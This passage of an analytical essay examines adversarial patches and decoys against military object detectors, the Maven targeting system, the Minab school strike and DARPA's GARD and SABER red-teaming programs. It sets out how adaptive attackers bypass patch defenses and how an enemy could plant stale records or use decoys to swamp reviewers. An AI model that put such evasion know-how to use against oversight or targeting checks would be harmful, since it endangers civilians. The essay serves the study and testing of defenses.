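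Other defenses try to find a patch and remove it from the image. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) noted that most of this work concerned visible light and that infrared had received little attention. The largest comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is also for visible light. It covers 11 defenses, 11 detectors and 94,000 images with patches. The detectors' average precision in finding people was about 31% without a defense and 77% with the best one, NutNet.

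That comparison used patches designed to fool the detectors, not the defenses. Zheng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew which defense they faced, and these attackers could substantially bypass many of the defenses. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up fairly well. PAD also scored almost as high as NutNet in the main comparison, but it takes about 30 seconds per image. An analyst studying photographs might accept that delay, but an orbiting interceptor may have to fire within 30 seconds of a launch.

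SAC also worked poorly against one patch design absent from its training data, leaving the detector with an average precision of only 4%. Average precision rose to 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a much wider range of patches, which still did not include that design. This suggests that varied training data can help against new attacks, although the defender can't know how different the next one will be.

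Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that, in the cases it covers, patches up to a given size and number cannot defeat them, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense. One method blanks out different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version no longer contains the patch.

Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defenses on YOLOv3. With one patch in the scene, these defenses raised average precision from 32% to about 69%, while the best uncertified defenses reached 87%. The 69% is a measured result, not a guaranteed minimum, and the guarantee may cover far fewer cases. The computing time of one of the certified defenses grows exponentially with the number of patches, and the published results cover at most two patches.

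Zimmer and colleagues' defense against projected infrared light scored up to 99% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. That figure is for their own attack, and a pattern redesigned to evade the defense might do better.

Comparing different sensors should help, because a pattern that fools an ordinary camera may be invisible to a thermal one. Researchers have designed patches to fool both, but in Chen and colleagues' comparison, one such patch hid people from a thermal detector only 21% of the time. Chen and colleagues were comparing the patch with their own method, so they had an interest in a low figure. Still, fooling two sensors with one object is probably harder than fooling one.

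Checking over time is also promising. If a patch hides a car in 80% of video frames and the frames are independent, the detector has an 89% chance of finding the car at least once in ten frames (1 − 0.8^10). In practice, consecutive frames show the patch from nearly the same angle, so the benefit would be smaller. Woo and Lee recommend such checks but did not test them. Another team has designed patches that disrupt object tracking between frames, so an attacker who knows about the checks may be able to adapt. No good published figures seem to exist for how well checks across sensors or over time work against such an attacker.

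### What would have to hold for missile tracking

These results would apply to a missile-tracking sensor only if the attacker could fit a useful pattern into the few pixels that the target occupies. When the whole target fits inside one pixel, the sensor records only its total brightness in each wavelength band, so a patch can only make the target brighter or dimmer. Changing the target's brightness is much closer to the design of missile decoys than to the experiments with cars and pedestrians.

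Adversarial examples also give the attacker less advantage when the target is small. Carefully chosen changes were about 440 times as powerful as random ones in an image with 196,608 numbers, but only three times as powerful on a target of nine pixels, because the advantage is the square root of the number of values. If the software studies the target over time, a hundred images of nine pixels contain 900 values, which raises the advantage to a factor of 30. To use that advantage, the attacker would have to control how the target's brightness changed from moment to moment, as seen by every sensor watching it.

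The attacker would also have to control the signal that the software uses. During boost, warning satellites detect mainly the exhaust, so a patch on the missile's body would make almost no difference. In midcourse, the body's faint glow matters more, but a kill vehicle resolves shapes too late to change targets.

These results also apply only if the tracking software uses machine learning in a way that resembles the tested detectors, and no public record shows that any working missile-defense sensor does. Software that follows a moving point and checks its path against the laws of motion would not have the same weaknesses as software that looks for cars in single images, though it could have others. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes several neural networks for detecting tiny infrared targets. Some are called "adversarial", but the word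 refers to a training method in which two networks compete, not to an attack. It is unclear whether anyone has published an attack on a detector of this kind.

The attacker would also need a copy of the target model, a similar model from which the attack transfers, or a way to see the target model's output for many trial inputs. Secrecy makes each of these hard to get, though a hack or leak could change that.

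Detectors may still be vulnerable when targets are small, because small targets also make some defenses harder to use. Software can't cut a patch out of a target that covers three pixels, and blanking out part of the image may remove the target too. A change in brightness alone might fool a poorly designed detector.

The experiments are a much better guide to the risk for small drones looking for vehicles, because a vehicle fills many pixels at 60 meters and the attacker may be able to practice on the same public detector the drone uses.

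## AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and Iran

The patch experiments tested detectors on their own. Armies combine detectors with intelligence records and human judgment, and any of these can be wrong. In Ukraine, both sides try to mislead each other with decoys and disguises. In Iran, the United States bombed a school on the first day of the 2026 war, apparently because its records were years out of date. Nobody has reported that Iran deceived the Americans, but an enemy could exploit the weaknesses that the strike exposed.

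### What Maven does

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could search drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the system's two main parts. Detectors trained on huge numbers of drone and satellite images find people, vehicles and other objects. A single display then combines the detectors' output with radar data, text reports and other intelligence.

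Maven also ranks targets and helps choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force says Anthropic's language model Claude added a "reasoning layer". People then decide what to strike.

| Step | How false or stale information can enter |
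|---|---|
| Gather images and reports | The enemy stages or hides something, or the image is years old |
| Detect objects | The detector accepts a decoy or misses a disguised vehicle |
| Combine with stored records | A record describes what a site used to be |
| Rank targets and suggest weapons | A mistaken target gets a high priority |
| Review and approve | Reviewers see only the data that misled the software |
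| Assess the result | Nobody checks what the weapon actually hit |

Combining data can make a mistake look better confirmed than it is. If three databases list a building as a barracks, a planner may count them as three independent sources even when two of them copied the entry from the third, and the original entry may be old.

A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike, because detecting a vehicle doesn't identify the people inside. Shabibi, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software found a vehicle that the American operators had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

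Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is weak evidence against Maven because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the number of strikes that used Maven is secret.

### How accurate it is

In figures from 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or under 30% in bad conditions, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so Maven is probably better now, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer figures.

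Even a current percentage would not show how often Maven reports a tank that isn't there, or how well it works against an enemy trying to fool it.

Commanders have instead given figures for speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said it had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That helps pilots, because a warning that arrives half an hour late is useless to them. Choosing targets faster helps only if the targets are right. One user told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven let them approve up to 80 targets an hour instead of 30, cutting the average time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds.

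### Decoys and disguises in Ukraine

Ukraine has used decoys on a large scale. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys sound effective. Manufacturers also sell inflatable tanks and launchers, some with heaters that make them look warm to a thermal camera.

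In the Post's account, Russian drones spotted the wooden launchers and sent their positions to ships, which fired the missiles. This suggests that the decoys fooled people watching drone video. A detector trained on pictures of real launchers would probably also classify a good copy as real, because it uses only appearance, although a detail the carpenters left out might lead it to reject the copy. Nobody seems to have published a test of detectors on the decoys used in this war.

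Decoys are less effective against a system that watches a site for days. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35 fighter. He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. Even a realistic wooden launcher is suspicious if it never moves and no supply trucks visit it.

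Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. In 2023 it also began laying tires on the wings and bodies of the real bombers. The War Zone thought the tires were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored images than to be crude armor against drones, which is how some observers saw them. Ukraine was receiving or building such missiles at the time. Tires break up an aircraft's outline and change how warm its wings look.

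In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, used the tires on Russian aircraft as an example in a talk about AI. With tires on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treated this as confirmation of why Russia used the tires, but Moore was describing computer-vision models in general. She gave no figures and did not say that any missile had missed. The outlet had earlier reported that the tires' effectiveness was unknown.

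Moore's claim is plausible, because a pattern can disrupt a detector without being carefully designed. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, even a random pattern on a car's roof made the detector much less accurate. A Ukrainian drone developer also told Livingstone that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting.

There is little reason to think tires fool people. When Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, their video showed tires on some of the bombers they struck. People steered those drones for most or all of the flight, so the attack provides little evidence about how well software would have done.

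Moore was most concerned about how slowly armies update their software. She argued that troops who notice the tires should be able to label new pictures and retrain the model themselves. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The attacker's advantage comes as much from the defender's slow procedures as from any weakness in the model, so faster retraining would reduce it. But an enemy who knows that troops are collecting new training pictures can stage misleading scenes for them to photograph.

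### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

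A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target could take longer than that, because many teams worked in parallel and the military had prepared many of the targets long before the war. But a target prepared in advance has to be checked again before the strike, and the pace leaves less time for that. Noah Sylvia of the think tank RUSI said in March that commanders faced "greater pressure to create targets more quickly" (RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026)).

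By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and a United Nations mission counted 157 dead. Other reported tolls range from 165 to about 180.

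The school stood less than 100 yards from a long-established base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images described by Livingstone. A satellite picture from any recent year would therefore have shown the wall. An internet search could have found the school, which had a website and was active on social media.

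Press reports describe several failures, all of which could have contributed:

- Central Command set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.
- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the databases were not linked. The Decoder attributes this to the Los Angeles Times.
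- Alerts in the targeting software repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed to be verified again. Officials ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- The Pentagon had closed a program that might have caught the mistake. It called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

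Most of this comes from anonymous officials, and as of November 26 the Pentagon had not published the findings that would confirm or correct it. A preliminary inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then took over and submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command held on to it, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. On May 19 Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

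### How much the software contributed

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people rather than AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Both accounts can be true. If the stored record listed the site as a naval base, software that ranked naval bases highly would have recommended it while working as designed.

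The developers and commanders deny that AI made the decision. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Cooper has also said that humans always make the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human did so at Minab.

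This reply is probably accurate, but it doesn't settle much, because a person who approves a target can catch an error only with information that the software lacked. Semafor notes that people working from old data would probably not have questioned the target unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Suppose that 1% of 13,000 target records, or 130, are dangerously out of date. If reviewers compared each record with a recent picture and caught nine errors in ten, they would miss 13. They would miss nearly all 130 if they only reread the records, however conscientious they were.

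The evidence for stale data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a failure of AI. If CNN's account is right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it. The best argument that officials relied too much on AI is that getting orderly target lists quickly encouraged them to skip checks that a slower process would have required. That is plausible but hard to show without the Pentagon's findings. Officers under pressure can also make such mistakes without AI, as when the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

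AI could also have helped prevent the strike. The Decoder describes proposed software that would automatically check targets against other databases and might have found the analyst's note. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for protecting civilians because armed forces rarely ask for them.

### What an enemy could do with the same weaknesses

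An enemy that knows its opponent relies on old records may be able to mislead it without fooling a detector. It could move a headquarters and keep the old building looking occupied, so that the opponent spends expensive missiles on an empty site. A false report that got into a database could do lasting damage, because after a few years it would look like established fact.

An enemy could also use decoys to saturate human reviewers, as it might saturate interceptors. Every plausible decoy adds a target to check, and reviewers who are short of time check each one less carefully. Decoys may work especially well late in a campaign, when commanders have hit the obvious targets and are looking for more.

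Alerts about old data offer little protection if planners are used to dismissing them. Those planners would probably dismiss an alert about suspected deception too.

An enemy might want its opponent to hit civilians, since the political damage can outweigh any military loss. At the United Nations in November, Iran's ambassador cited the American use of AI as a cause of miscalculation and civilian deaths. Iran could make that argument without staging an incident, and there is no sign that it staged one.

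### GARD, SABER and the official rules

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programs on attacks against AI. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began around 2020 and has ended. Its main public products were Armory, a platform for running attacks against a model and measuring how well its defenses work, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses.

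GARD also produced a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that weren't there. The photographs were taken in public places, at different distances and angles and in different light. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), which describes the collection, found that the patches often lost their effect in these uncontrolled conditions but could still produce the chosen false detection. It also found that software could flag many of the patches as anomalies. This suggests that software may catch conspicuous patches, but it may be less likely to flag tires or a wooden launcher, which look like ordinary objects.

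A defense can easily seem better than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 published defenses they examined. Most of the developers had tried to test their work against attackers who knew how the defenses worked, but not thoroughly enough.

DARPA started the second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in 2025. It is meant to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI under realistic conditions. The methods include physical patches, corrupted training data and electronic warfare. SABER improves on GARD by testing whole systems instead of models on a computer. But it concentrates on autonomous ground and air vehicles, not on targeting software such as Maven, and DARPA does not seem to have published any results.

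Official rules already require some testing of this kind. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. But Maven recommends targets to people and is not a weapon, so the directive may not cover it. A manual from December 2024 explains how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, by about half.

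### What the tests leave out

In 2023 a National Academies study found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The Air Force has had three years to respond, but outsiders have little way to judge its progress because the Pentagon publishes almost nothing about how its targeting software performs under attack. The secrecy is partly justified, since a list of a detector's weaknesses would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could disclose whether it has tested Maven against decoys and stale records, and how often the final decision was wrong, without revealing how to fool the software.

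Most published research also tests the detector alone. At Minab, the reported failures were in the records, the links between databases and the handling of warnings, which an accurate detector would not have corrected. A more useful test would plant false and outdated records in a realistic target list and count how many the reviewers approved. The reviewers would have to work at wartime speed without knowing which records were planted. If they approved none of 300 planted records, testers could be about 95% confident that they would approve fewer than 1% of such records in similar conditions (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05).

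Lewis argues that checking the results afterward matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. "If you don't assess the effects of operations involving AI," Lewis told O'Connor, nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a stricter rule, which would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would put a military at a disadvantage in the middle of a war, and an enemy could try to trigger one by staging an incident. An audit has neither drawback. It is now nine months since Minab, and the Pentagon has apparently had most of an audit since April.
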